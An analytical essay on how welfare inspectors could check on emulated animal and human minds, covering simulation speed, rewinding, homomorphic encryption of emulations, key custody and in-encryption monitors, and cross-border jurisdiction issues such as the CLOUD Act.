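The largest detailed brain simulations now run slower than brains. The mouse cortex simulation on the supercomputer Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, GeekWire reported in November 2025. The simulation models each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, said simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

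Simpler neurons take less computation, but simulating large numbers of them is still slow. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a human brain simulator, lists an earlier run on Japan's K computer in which 1.86 billion neurons needed about 41 minutes for each second of brain time. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 11.2 million processor cores, but doesn't give its speed relative to real time. Both this model and the mouse cortex simulation leave out plasticity, the changes in connections through which brains learn, so neither could form lasting memories of mistreatment as an animal does.

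At the speed of the Fugaku simulation, a subjective year of mistreatment would take 32 years, so an inspector who came every three years or so would almost certainly arrive during it. But an eight-hour visit would cover only 15 minutes of the mouse's life, which is not much behaviour to judge from.

AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* sets out the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same memory. By that rule, running at k = 1,000 would take a thousand times as many processors as real time, for a thousandth as long. A host that rented processors by the hour would pay about the same for the mistreated year at either speed, so the price might not deter anyone, though finding that many processors at once would be harder.

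The rule is also optimistic because the processors have to exchange signals. When Feng and colleagues doubled the number of machines simulating half a brain, from 9,216 to 18,432, efficiency fell from 93% to 71%, so twice the hardware ran only about one and a half times as fast. Their network takes about a microsecond to pass a signal from one machine to the next. At k = 1,000, a model that makes ten thousand updates per subjective second would have a tenth of a microsecond for each update. Engineers can hide much of the delay, since most signals between distant parts of a brain take many updates to arrive, but the quickest connections leave no time for this. Signals in a mouse emulation on a few neighbouring chips would travel shorter distances. Still, a thousandfold speed-up is a guess about future hardware, and nobody has come near it with a detailed model of a mammal's brain.

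### What rewinding removes

The formula understates an inspector's chances with living animals, because scars and fearful behaviour outlast the mistreatment. Suppose the after-effects stay visible for R years of clock time. The chance that a visit falls within either the episode or its aftermath is

P = 1 − exp(−λ(S/k + R))

If signs of mistreatment last six months (R) and inspectors visit every three years on average, the chance (P) that a visit falls during a year's mistreatment of a living mouse, or while the signs last, is about 39%. If a host runs an emulated mouse through the same subjective year at 1,000 times ordinary speed (k = 1,000) and then returns it to ordinary speed, P is still about 15%, because the mouse keeps flinching for months. Rewinding the mouse without speeding it up removes the signs (R = 0) and leaves P at 28%. Doing both reduces P to 0.033%.

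After the rewind, the inspector sees a healthy mouse. It doesn't shrink from a hand because the rewind erased any experience that taught it to, and a veterinarian would be right to pass it as fit. Interviews fail in the same way. A human emulation who had been hurt and then rewound could honestly say, in private and without fear of the host, that nobody had ever hurt her.

Forgetting a pain doesn't make it any less bad. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025), a philosophy paper, considers someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it has lasted no more than five. Her mistake doesn't make her any better off. Conversely, one minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes is not as bad as six minutes of pain. By the same reasoning, rewinding a mouse doesn't make the original episode less bad. It can prevent the fear and distress that would have followed, which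 is a real benefit, but the host does this by discarding the mouse that went through the episode. People who disagree about personal identity will disagree about whether that mouse has died or only lost its memory.

Hosts would also have honest reasons to rewind. Experimenters want untrained animals in identical condition, and a saved state can supply them repeatedly. A laboratory could run a painful one-hour trial 500 times from one file, and the saved mouse would have experienced none of them. If the laboratory used a new living mouse each time, European rules would require it to record all 500. A total ban on rewinding would stop much legitimate research, so it seems better to make hosts register every restart, perhaps with a hardware counter that prevents an unnoticed return to an old state. Rewinding a mouse also doesn't change the staff's memories, the experimental results or the electricity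 bill, so an inspector may learn more from a technician than from the emulated mind.

### Whether a fast year is a full year of pain

The calculation so far assumes that a subjective year of mistreatment at k = 1,000 is as bad as a year of it at ordinary speed. Bostrom and Shulman would agree, because they measure the duration of an experience as clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. They hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Mogensen doubts that subjective duration matters in itself. If clock time is the right measure, the mouse has had 8.76 hours of pain.

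Mogensen's main argument is that the best theories of what makes time feel long give no reason to think a longer-feeling pain is worse. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips attribute the apparent slowing of time in accidents to the speed of our thoughts relative to the events around us. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. But it is hard to see why the relative speed of someone's thoughts should, by itself, make a pain better or worse.

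Another theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Mogensen thinks extra frames might make pain worse in general if we were briefly unconscious between them, because packing the frames closer together would fill more of the time with pain. But if a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + y/x. With 10-millisecond frames and 30-millisecond gaps, the limit is four. As Mogensen argues, the pain would then be worse because it filled more clock time.

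Many people find the opposite view obvious when they think about simulations. Mogensen imagines a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record her neural activity throughout her life, and a computer replays it after her death. One replay takes less than an hour and another takes decades. The experiences are the same, and nobody living through them could tell which one it was, so it seems neither replay can contain more suffering than the other.

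Mogensen replies by imagining a much simpler mind, with almost no memory, that feels one constant pain for either one second or two. Each instant t of the shorter pain can be matched with instant 2t of the longer one, and the matched instants feel exactly alike, yet the longer pain is surely worse. Some people argue that identical computations must produce identical welfare, because a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has no clock time. Mogensen answers that this is a known shortcoming of the model, since experiences do take time.

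The two-second example depends on a pain that is present at every instant, and an emulation's pain may not be. In the comments on Mogensen's post *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a reader pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals inside it. The reader thought such waits mattered no more than time spent unconscious. If so, a slow replay of Simone's life contains no more pain than a fast one. In his paper, Mogensen acknowledges that someone who thinks experience has gaps might reject the assumption that the replays fill different amounts of time.

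The reader's objection is strong, because a pause is a very long wait between steps. If an emulated mouse keeps feeling pain between updates, then pausing it for a year in the middle of a painful procedure would seem to give it a year of pain. Few people would believe that a file on a disk was in pain all that time. Defenders of clock time could say that experience continues through short waits and stops during long ones, but they would then have to explain where the limit lies and why.

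If clock time is nevertheless the right measure, speed is much less of a problem for inspectors. A host who ran the mouse a thousand times faster would make the episode harder to find, but also a thousand times less bad. Slow emulations would be the greater worry, because at the speed of the Fugaku simulation, a painful procedure lasting one subjective hour would count as 32 hours of pain.

Mogensen isn't certain either. In his post he gives a probability of 10 to 30% that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in ways that matter morally, compared with the 70% given by the researcher Jason Schukraft. He adds that his view is not very stable. If an inspectorate applied the 10% figure to emulations, the mistreated year would have a 10% chance of counting as 8,760 hours and a 90% chance of counting as 8.76, an average of about 884 hours, or about a hundred times the clock time.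 Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to average over moral views like this, but it would be rash to ignore the speed factor just because there is a 90% chance that it doesn't matter. With the speed factor in the register, officials could work out the total on either view.

### The claim to run in real time

In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg raised the idea of "time-rate rights", in particular whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can deal properly with the society outside. A mind running at a thirty-second of normal speed would have less than one subjective day to answer a letter with a 30-day deadline. At 1,000 times normal speed, waiting a day for someone's reply would take 2.7 subjective years. A host could therefore isolate a person just by changing their speed, which is a good reason to recognise some such right for human emulations.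 An emulated mouse has no outside affairs, and it couldn't detect a change of speed if its virtual surroundings kept pace with it.

Honouring the claim could be expensive. By Hanson's rule, running the mouse cortex simulation in real time would take the equivalent of 32 Fugakus, and a human brain in similar detail would need far more. A strict right to real time might therefore amount to a ban on starting the first human emulations. Such a ban may be the right policy if the alternative is a life cut off from everyone else. Later emulations might prefer to run slowly to save money, so they should probably be able to waive the right.

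An upper limit on speed would help inspection more. Capping k at 1 would bring the chance of arriving during a year of mistreatment back to 28%, but it would rule out fast experiments. And inspectors could check a mind's speed only during a visit, so a host could exceed the limit after they left.

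## What can an inspector examine when there is no body and the mind may be encrypted?

Even if an emulated mouse is running at ordinary speed and the host has not rewound it, an inspector still has to find out how it is doing. With a living mouse, they would start with the body. Inspectors and veterinarians feel the spine and hips to judge how thin a mouse is, watch it walk, and look for wounds, a ruffled coat or a neglected nest. They can also use the mouse grimace scale, on which an observer scores how far a mouse has narrowed its eyes, bulged its nose and cheeks, and moved its ears and whiskers.

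These signs can mislead, because mice tend to hide pain when people are near. But a keeper can't easily fake them, for example by making an underfed mouse look well fed.

### The body on the screen

An emulated mouse becomes thin only if somebody has programmed its virtual body to do so. That body is a separate piece of software that receives the brain's signals to the muscles, calculates the body's movements and sends sensations back. The mouse's weight is a number in that software. A host could send the brain hunger signals for a subjective month without changing the number, and the mouse would feel starved but look well fed. A host could also send pain signals directly to the brain without wounding the virtual body.

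Another program draws the picture the inspector sees, and the host controls that program too. The host could put a relaxed face on a grimacing mouse, or show a recording or a different instance instead. An emulation without a virtual body would give the inspector nothing to look at.

An inspectorate could bring its own virtual body and cage, connect the emulated brain to them and watch what the mouse does. The mouse's behaviour would then be better evidence, but the host would still choose which mouse to hand over, and the mouse might find a sudden change of body distressing.

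### Reading the whole brain

An unencrypted emulation has no physical body to examine, but it can provide evidence that no animal can. Researchers can record only a small part of a living mouse's brain at a time, while an emulation's state already includes the activity of every neuron in the model. An inspector with access to that data could examine the brain's pain pathways directly instead of relying on the virtual body. Software could check the same pathways between visits.

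The numbers are hard to interpret. The inspector needs to know which number stands for which neuron, and a dishonest host could supply a false map. Even with an accurate map, somebody has to decide which patterns of activity indicate pain.

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent. They designed it for advanced digital systems in general but think it suits whole brain emulation best. They don't want to wait for an agreed theory of consciousness, since current theories range from the view that electrons are conscious to the view that human consciousness is an illusion. They also reject purely behavioural tests, because people can suffer without showing it.

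*Access* depends on the functional connectedness test. A digital system passes if the laws of nature would allow someone to turn it gradually into a normally functioning human, meaning a conscious, rational adult without impairments or drugs. Every stage must preserve the system's fine-grained functional organisation, which is the level of detail that fixes what it can do, and no step may replace more than a tenth of the system. The test doesn't require anyone to carry out the change.

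Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is the reason to trust the test. It adds a switch to his thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. Suppose surgeons replace a person's brain with chips, a tenth at a time, while she looks at a red apple, and the finished chip brain would see the apple as green. At least one of the ten steps must then change the colour noticeably. The surgeons install both the neural and the chip version of that part and switch between them. Her experience jumps from red to green and back, but both versions do the same job, so she keeps saying that she sees a red apple and that nothing odd is happening. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a large change in her own experience, so they conclude that the chip brain's experiences, if it has any, are similar to the original's.

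The argument shows only that experiences would be similar, because a small enough change might go unnoticed. It also applies only where one system can be gradually changed into the other. A person made of antimatter might have the same organisation as you, but replacing your parts with theirs one at a time would cause an explosion, so the argument doesn't show what that person would feel.

The *Monitor* stage tracks the system's functional states and looks for markers of suffering, including reports, behaviour and any neural signatures that cognitive science has found or later finds in humans. The *Prevent* stage keeps the system out of states with these markers, either by shielding it from what would cause them or by changing how it processes the stimulus. Engineers are not allowed to delete the brain's pain centre, because the result would no longer be functionally connected to a normal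 human and they would lose their grounds for saying what it felt. Saad and Bradley would prefer a stricter version that permits only states that clearly mark the absence of suffering.

Saad and Bradley admit that their test excludes any advanced mind with a non-human design, which makes the strategy less likely to be adopted. They also admit that the test is hard to check, because building the intermediate stages would create minds that had not yet passed it, so engineers would need a theoretical proof. Finally, they concede that defenders of integrated information theory and of one family of philosophical theories of perception can resist the switch argument, though they reject these theories on other grounds.

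### Can the test work for a mouse?

An emulated mouse fails the test as written, because nobody could turn it into a normal human while preserving its organisation. Saad and Bradley leave animals for future research. The obvious adaptation is to ask whether the emulation is functionally connected to a healthy living mouse.

The test is hard to apply to an emulated mouse because it transfers knowledge that people already have. Saad and Bradley see no point in applying it to humans whose experiences are inaccessible to us, and a mouse's experiences are much less accessible than a typical person's. But inspectors don't need a full account of what a mouse experiences. Suppose researchers find neural activity in living mice that accompanies grimacing and disappears when the mouse gets a painkiller. If the emulation passes the adapted test, the same activity in the emulation is about as good a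 sign of pain as it is in the animal.

The switch argument is also weaker for mice, because it relies on a rational subject who ought to notice the change. It is less strange that a mouse might not notice red turning into green. Pain makes a better case than colour, because if the switch turned pain into pleasure and left behaviour unchanged, the mouse would keep struggling to escape something it enjoyed. That seems odd enough to give the adapted test some weight, although much less than the original has for humans.

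Early emulations would probably fail even the adapted test. A mouse model that left out most chemical signalling, as the fly models do, would not have a mouse's fine-grained organisation. Its pain markers might be missing or mean something different.

Researchers who study pain also can't follow the *Prevent* rule without giving up their experiments, but they could still use the monitoring. European law already grades animal procedures by severity, and a continuous record of pain markers would let an inspector check whether an experiment had stayed within its permitted grade. For a living mouse, the inspector has to rely largely on the laboratory's own observations.

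### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

A host can block all of this by encrypting the emulation. Ordinary encryption protects a file only while it sits on a disk, because a computer has to decrypt the file before using it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on data without decrypting it. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first scheme in 2009.

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, give a simplified scheme that shows the principle. The secret key is a prime number p. To encrypt a number x, its owner picks any whole number q and computes

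c = x + pq

To decrypt c, the owner divides it by the key p and keeps the remainder. Suppose the key is 101 and the owner wants to hide the numbers 2 and 3. With q = 4, the 2 becomes 2 + 4 × 101 = 406. With q = 6, the 3 becomes 3 + 6 × 101 = 609. The host, which doesn't know the key, adds 406 and 609 to get 1,015 and multiplies them to get 247,254. When the owner divides these results by 101, the remainders are 5 and 6, the sum and product of 2 and 3. The host has done the arithmetic without learning any of these four numbers.

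Addition, subtraction and multiplication are enough to run any program. If x and y are bits, each 0 or 1, then "x and y" is xy, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). A host could therefore apply the update rule to the encrypted state of a mouse's brain and get the encrypted next state, without seeing whether any neuron had fired.

This version would be easy to break. If a host learned that 707 and 1,111 were both encryptions of zero, it could find the key, 101, by taking their largest common factor. To prevent this, secure schemes add a little random noise to each encrypted number. The noise grows with every operation and would eventually make the answer impossible to decrypt correctly, so the computer has to reduce it repeatedly, a step called bootstrapping.

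The refreshing and the size of the numbers make encrypted computation slow. Rough estimates for ordinary processors range from thousands to about a million times slower than the same calculation without encryption, depending on the scheme and the task. Engineers are designing special chips to narrow the gap. At 10,000 times slower, an emulation that could run in real time without encryption would take about 27 years to live through one subjective day. No host could do much with an encrypted mouse emulation at that speed, so inspectors will probably meet unencrypted emulations first.

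Homomorphic encryption hides the data but not the program. An inspector who examined what the host was running could recognise the update rule for a mouse's brain, but could not tell whether the mouse was asleep or in agony. A host could hide the species too by running a general-purpose program and putting the brain model in the encrypted data, or by using program obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works.

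An encrypted mind couldn't call for help either. A reader of Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* asked whether someone inside could get a signal out through the encryption, for instance through the timing of the calculations. Aaronson replied that if this were possible, the scheme would be insecure.

### Would anyone be there to suffer?

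Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a thought experiment from his former student Andy Drucker. A computer runs a homomorphically encrypted simulation of your brain, and the only copy of the decryption key is in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer seems to be shuffling random strings. Aaronson asks whether it would be producing your consciousness.

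Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably could, and that the mind could remain conscious even if no key existed anywhere. She assumes that a digital computer can be conscious when it runs a program such as a brain emulation, and that physics allows secure homomorphic encryption. The rest of the argument goes in three stages:

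1. Someone encrypts the emulation and leaves the key beside the machine. The encryption is then just one more layer of software. If it removed consciousness, a company could encrypt its emulated workers, decrypt what they produced and claim that nobody had experienced doing the work, even if the work included papers about consciousness.
2. Someone moves the key away, a centimetre at a time, until it is a light year from the machine. It is hard to believe that any one centimetre switches consciousness off, or that consciousness fades with distance while the results stay the same.
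3. Someone destroys the key. If that ended the experience, the mind would depend on an event a light year away that it had no way of observing.

Readers can reject the argument at several points, most of which jessicata lists. Anyone who agrees with Searle that consciousness needs biology will reject the first assumption. The second fails if the universe allows enough computing power to break every such encryption scheme. Someone could also accept that ordinary digital minds are conscious but deny that encrypted ones are, even when the key is at hand, a view she calls "picky quasi-functionalism". Finally, a reader could hold that consciousness can depend on distant events that make no physical difference to the machine.

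For people who already accept digital minds, the first stage matters most. One reason to resist it is that encryption breaks the one-to-one match between brain states and computer states that Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation requires. With the key 101, a firing neuron could appear as 1, 102 or 708, and only someone with the key can tell that these mean the same thing. But ordinary chips don't strictly provide a one-to-one match either, since a chip represents a 1 by a range of voltages. An engineer can read a voltage without a secret key, but it would be surprising if a mind's existence depended on how easily an engineer could read its states.

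If the argument works, an encrypted mind knows things about itself that nobody could work out in a practical amount of time, even from a complete description of the physical world. jessicata thinks this leaves three possibilities: mental facts go beyond what reality can efficiently determine, reality has more computing power than physics does, or reality contains more information than physics does. Whichever is true, a perfect scan of every atom in the machine wouldn't help inspectors find out whether the mouse was in pain.

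One reader objected that encryption is only a reversible translation, so an observer clever enough to find a mind in an ordinary brain might find it in the encrypted version too. jessicata answered that the encryption presumably makes the search impossibly long. That seems right, since a quick way to find the mind would also break the encryption.

Vanessa Kosoy argued in the comments on Aaronson's post that someone who doesn't know the key should expect no experiences inside the encryption. On her account, which she sketched only informally, the universe is running a program only if different outputs from the program would have meant a different physical history. She defines this relative to what a particular observer knows. To someone without the key, the encrypted states look random whatever the program does, so for them it isn't running. This is awkward for welfare, because the same computer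 could be running a tortured mind for a host who has the key and no mind for an inspector who doesn't.

Aaronson has explored a different condition for consciousness, though he does not claim to believe it. A conscious system must continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records, in a way that no clean digital description could capture. An emulation on an ordinary computer has such a description by design. On this view, it would not be conscious, whether encrypted or not, and a welfare inspector would have nothing to protect.

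### One computation, two minds

In a paper posted in 2020, Wegloop and Vach use encryption to argue that a computer can't reproduce a particular human's experiences. They show that one encrypted number can hide two different bits. The number 10 decrypts to 1 with the key 3, because dividing 10 by 3 leaves 1, and to 0 with the key 5. The numbers 15, 6 and 16 encrypt the other three pairs of bits, so a list of such numbers can encrypt two unrelated files at once. They encrypted two nine-bit files in one list and ran it through a small circuit of ten logical operations. The result was −1,223,600,000, which decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5, the right answer for each file.

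Suppose the program simulates a person. With one key, the input is a video of someone asking "What is your name?", and with the other it is a video of a cat playing with yarn. If a simulation that behaves like a person also has that person's experiences, a single run must be two quite different experiences, which Wegloop and Vach consider a contradiction. They discuss whether the way the encrypted file was made could settle which experience occurs, but a random number generator might have produced the same file, and then nothing would settle it. They conclude that any experiences simulations have are generally unlike those of the people they imitate.

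If this is right, inspectors could no longer treat signs of distress in the neural activity as evidence that the mouse was suffering, even in an unencrypted emulation. But the argument would not show that the host was causing no suffering, since Wegloop and Vach leave open whether simulations feel anything. They advise caution because people are strongly inclined to think that actions that benefit them cause no suffering.

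The simplest reply is that the run contains two minds. Each encrypted number carries two bits, and every addition or multiplication processes both, so the machine does two calculations. Wegloop and Vach note that it could simulate two video calls in the number of steps needed for one.

They consider a reply of this kind and object that if a computation creates every experience someone could read into it, a shaken box of sand would also create human experiences, given the right way of reading the grains. But a reading of the sand has to be chosen to fit the desired result, whereas the keys 3 and 5 work for any input. Most other keys produce nonsense. The key 7, for example, turns 15, 6, 10 and 16 into 1, 6, 3 and 2, and only the 1 is a bit. A reader of jessicata's essay suggested using complexity to rule out contrived interpretations, and such a rule would keep the two simulated people and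 exclude the sand. It leaves open exactly how simple an interpretation must be, but it removes the contradiction.

On balance, anyone who takes the suffering of ordinary emulations seriously should take the suffering of encrypted ones seriously too. Officials might one day find a running encrypted emulation whose key no longer exists. Deleting it could kill someone who was living well, and leaving it running could prolong years of torture. The best choice would be to pause it and keep the file, since somebody may eventually break the encryption.

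### Privacy for people, secrecy for hosts

There are good reasons to encrypt emulations. Gizmodo warns that they could lack privacy. Anyone who reads an emulated human's state has access to her memories and to thoughts she has told nobody, which is far more than a police search of her house would reveal. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that developing brain emulation openly would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. Homomorphic encryption would keep an emulated person's memories secret even if the computer's operator was dishonest.

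Encrypting an emulated person's mind would protect her privacy, but it would do much less to stop the operator from hurting her. In the simplified scheme, an unencrypted 1 decrypts to 1 under any key, so an operator who knew which inputs carried pain could set them all to 1 without reading anything. Real schemes also let the operator combine encrypted data with values it chooses, and the operator could copy, pause or rewind the encrypted file like any other. Because of the encryption, nobody outside could tell that she was in pain.

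The balance is easier to strike for mice because they have no secrets to protect. Encrypting an emulated mouse mainly benefits the host, who may want to keep a commercial model from competitors. Inspectors already see confidential work in laboratories and have a duty not to disclose it. It would be reasonable to ban running an encrypted animal unless the inspectorate can have it decrypted. Emulated people need a compromise that lets an inspector detect abuse without reading their minds.

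### Who should hold the key?

A third party, such as a court or a guardian, could hold the key and decrypt the mind when an inspector showed good reason. The key could be split among five custodians, any three of whom could use it together, to guard against a corrupt or careless keyholder. But full decryption would still give the inspector a readable copy of the whole person. A thief who got both the key and the files could read every state encrypted with that key.

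A better arrangement is to decrypt only the answer to a question. Since homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data, a program could check the encrypted brain for markers of suffering and produce an encrypted yes or no. Suppose the test is positive only if two markers are both present, and they appear in encrypted form as 102 and 708. The program multiplies them to get 72,216. A custodian divides this by the key, 101, and gets a remainder of 1, which means both markers are present. In a secure scheme, the custodian would learn nothing else about the person.

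The custodians should decrypt results only from a short, published list of tests, because someone who could ask unlimited yes-or-no questions could extract a whole memory. The test could also give false alarms, and it would be no more reliable than the markers it looked for. For an emulated human those markers could be fairly good, because people can say when they are suffering and researchers can compare those reports with their brain activity.

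A dishonest host might still submit the wrong mind for testing. Wegloop and Vach don't discuss inspection, but their double encryption suggests one way to do this. A host could hide a contented person and a tortured one in the same numbers, then give the custodians only the key to the contented one. Their scheme is not secure, and a secure one might not allow quite the same trick, but a host could get a similar result by running a second encrypted mind beside the first. Custodians should therefore generate the keys themselves, and inspectors would need some proof of what else was running on the machine.

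A monitor could also be put inside the encryption. Aaronson recounts a case, described by the physicist Daniel Gottesman, that shows what such a monitor could and couldn't do. Alice wants to read some homomorphically encrypted emails. She has the public key that encrypts data but not the key that decrypts it. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the emulation with the public key and runs it together with the emails. If encrypted minds are conscious, Alice experiences reading the emails. But she can't tell anyone outside what they say, because extracting that information is as hard as breaking the encryption. Running the whole calculation backwards would bring her out again, but with no memory of what she had read.

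An approved monitor would be in Alice's position. It needn't be a mind, and ethically it probably shouldn't be, since a conscious monitor would be confined with the person it was watching. A simple program encrypted under the same key could read every neuron. It couldn't report a crime on its own, but if it detected severe pain, it could block the pain signals or put the emulation into dreamless sleep. This would carry out the *Prevent* part of Saad and Bradley's strategy without anyone outside seeing the person's thoughts.

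But a host could torment the person repeatedly without penalty, because nobody would know that the monitor had intervened. So the monitor should also produce one encrypted bit each day recording whether it had intervened, and the custodians could decrypt only that bit. A host could defeat this arrangement by running a copy of the person without the monitor, so officials would need proof that every instance included the approved monitor.

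## Whose rules apply when a mind can be moved or split across borders?

A country could require every host to run an approved monitor, but a host that disliked the rule could run its emulations in another country. Animal inspection has the same limit, since an American inspector has no right to enter a laboratory in Shanghai. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Agriculture may pursue an inquiry "in any part of the United States", including its territories, and anyone who forcibly obstructs an inspector faces up to three years in prison. British inspectors visit the places that licences name.

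Borders cause less trouble with living animals because moving them is slow and easy to notice. American law covers the carriers that transport them as well as the laboratories. The European Union checks animals and their health papers at border posts, and primates need permits under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Governments and companies can also stop the traffic. *Invasive Research on Non-Human Primates* (Padrell, Llorente and Amici, 2021) reports that most airlines now refuse to carry primates for invasive research. The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* reports that China banned wild animal exports in February 2020 and allowed exceptions for research only with government approval. American laboratories, which had bought most of their monkeys from Chinese farms, soon ran short.

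### The neuroscientist who moved to Shanghai

Researchers can cross borders more easily than monkeys can. In 2014 the German campaign group SOKO Tierschutz placed a caretaker in the laboratory of Nikos Logothetis, who studied perception in monkeys at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen. The caretaker secretly filmed about 100 hours of footage over six months. German television showed footage of monkeys with metal ports in their skulls, including one that vomited, apparently because electrodes had damaged blood vessels in its brain. Protests and death threats followed. In May 2015 the Max Planck Society (2015) announced that Logothetis would finish his approved primate experiments and then work only with rodents.

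According to Speaking of Research, a group that supports Nikos Logothetis, the authorities found no serious violations and a court dismissed the remaining case in December 2018 (*World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China*, 2020). In January 2020 Logothetis announced that he would co-direct a new centre in Shanghai with room for up to 6,000 primates. He was still packing up the Tübingen laboratory in mid-2021.

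Padrell and colleagues, who want to ban invasive research on primates, treat the move as an example of scientists escaping stricter rules. China's welfare rules for laboratory animals are ministry guidelines and carry lower penalties than other countries' laws. *Animal models of critical illness in the Asia–Pacific region*, published in 2026, still describes them as largely administrative and harder to enforce than European or American rules. Speaking of Research (2020) answers that different rules need not mean lower ethical standards, and that scientists move for better facilities and new opportunities. Logothetis praised China's gene-editing groups, but he also said the authorities and the public there accepted primate research much more than Europeans did.

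The case is weak evidence that inspection drives research abroad, because German authorities had approved his experiments and public hostility seems to have mattered more. It does show that a laboratory can move abroad to continue work that has become too difficult at home. Germany's ban on killing male chicks is a clearer example of a law moving a practice abroad. *The fate of surplus laboratory animals* (2023) reports that German egg producers increasingly import hens from countries where the killing is still legal. *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* (2022) found that clinical trials also moved to places with weaker privacy protection after the European Union and California tightened their data laws, but it could not prove that the laws were the cause.

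### How long a saved state takes to leave

Logothetis took well over a year to move, but an emulation could move much faster. Sending B bytes over a link that carries r bits a second takes 8B/r seconds, so sending one petabyte at 100 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much storage a human emulation would need at several levels of detail. They also put a macaque's synapse count at 14% of a human's, and a mouse's at 0.1%. If storage grows in proportion to synapse count, the sizes and transfer times at 100 gigabits a second are roughly as follows.

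| What the model tracks | Human | Macaque | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 TB, 67 minutes | 7 TB, 9 minutes | 0.05 TB, 4 seconds |
| Single neurons that fire | 8,000 TB, 7.4 days | 1,120 TB, 25 hours | 8 TB, 11 minutes |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 TB, 9.3 days | 1,400 TB, 31 hours | 10 TB, 13 minutes |
| Chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 1,000,000 TB, 2.5 years | 140,000 TB, 130 days | 1,000 TB, 22 hours |

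An emulated mouse could be sent abroad in the time it takes an inspector to sign in at reception, so officials would have to cut the network connection before they arrived. If human emulations need the detail in the second or third row, a court would have days to act, and someone monitoring the network could notice the transfer. But a host with ten such links could cut the transfer time to a tenth.

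A host can also prepare before an inspector arrives. In the second row, half of the file records which neurons connect to which, and the host could send that half months earlier. The other 4,000 terabytes would take 3.7 days. If the host instead kept an ordinary backup abroad and updated it every night, it wouldn't need to send anything when the inspector arrived, and a copy would remain abroad even if it surrendered the original.

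### One mind in two countries

A host might also run different parts of one brain in different countries. The main obstacle is delay, since light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a host puts the left half of a human brain in one data centre and the right half in another. If the quickest signal between the halves takes d milliseconds in a living brain and n milliseconds over the network, the highest speed factor at which every signal arrives on time is

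k = d/n

With d = 10, the two halves could be up to 2,000 kilometres apart and still run in real time. Dublin and Frankfurt are close enough, but an emulation split between Frankfurt and Virginia could run at only about 0.3 times real speed. Some fibres in a real brain carry signals across in less time than d = 10 allows, so the host might have to run the emulation more slowly or accept small errors. Network capacity looks like less of a problem. About 200 million fibres join the two halves of a human brain, and if each fired once a second and each signal took eight bytes, the traffic would be about 13 gigabits a second. An emulated mouse would fit on a few dozen chips in one room, so a host's main reason to split one would be to confuse the authorities. Nobody has yet tried splitting an emulation this way.

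Splitting an emulated mind between data centres in two countries could let its operator avoid welfare inspection. If half of the mind ran in Dublin, Irish inspectors who entered the data centre there would find only that half, and a test for pain might need data from both. Each country could also argue that the mind was in the other. Lawmakers could prevent that dispute by treating a mind as present wherever any part of it runs.

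Either country could then stop the whole mind, because neither half can work normally without signals from the other. But officials would need to pause both halves together. If they switched off only their own, the other half might keep running with much of its input missing, which could be frightening or painful. The host could also replace the seized half from a backup in a third country. Officials would do better to pressure the host, if it has staff, money or customers in their jurisdiction.

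### Laws that reach abroad

The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American law enforcement can make communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction hand over data wherever they store it (Daskal, 2026, *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*). If a host kept an emulation's saved state on an American cloud company's servers in Frankfurt, prosecutors in Virginia could demand the file. Balsillie Papers' *Special Report Canadian Data* (2026), which opposes a Canadian agreement with the United States, objects that American authorities can already obtain Canadians' data without notifying them or having a Canadian judge review the demand.

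The Act would be much less useful to a welfare inspector. It is meant for criminal investigations, not routine visits. Investigators would get a copy of the file, but the Act wouldn't stop the mind from running or remove the host's own copies. It would not cover a host that ran its own servers abroad and offered no service to the public, though that host might still be subject to an ordinary subpoena. If the host had encrypted the mind, investigators might receive a file they couldn't read.

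Other countries can make direct requests to American providers only under an agreement with Washington. Britain has had one in force since 2022 and Australia since 2024, according to Lawfare, and their requests may not target Americans. Daskal reports that talks with Canada and the European Union have stalled, and DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) attributes the freeze in the European talks to events in 2026. Both existing agreements cover only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The animal welfare charge against Envigo was a misdemeanour, which in America carries at most one year, so a foreign offence with a similar penalty would not qualify. CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* points out that the CLOUD Act did not replace mutual legal assistance treaties. Countries can still use these, but a request often takes months.

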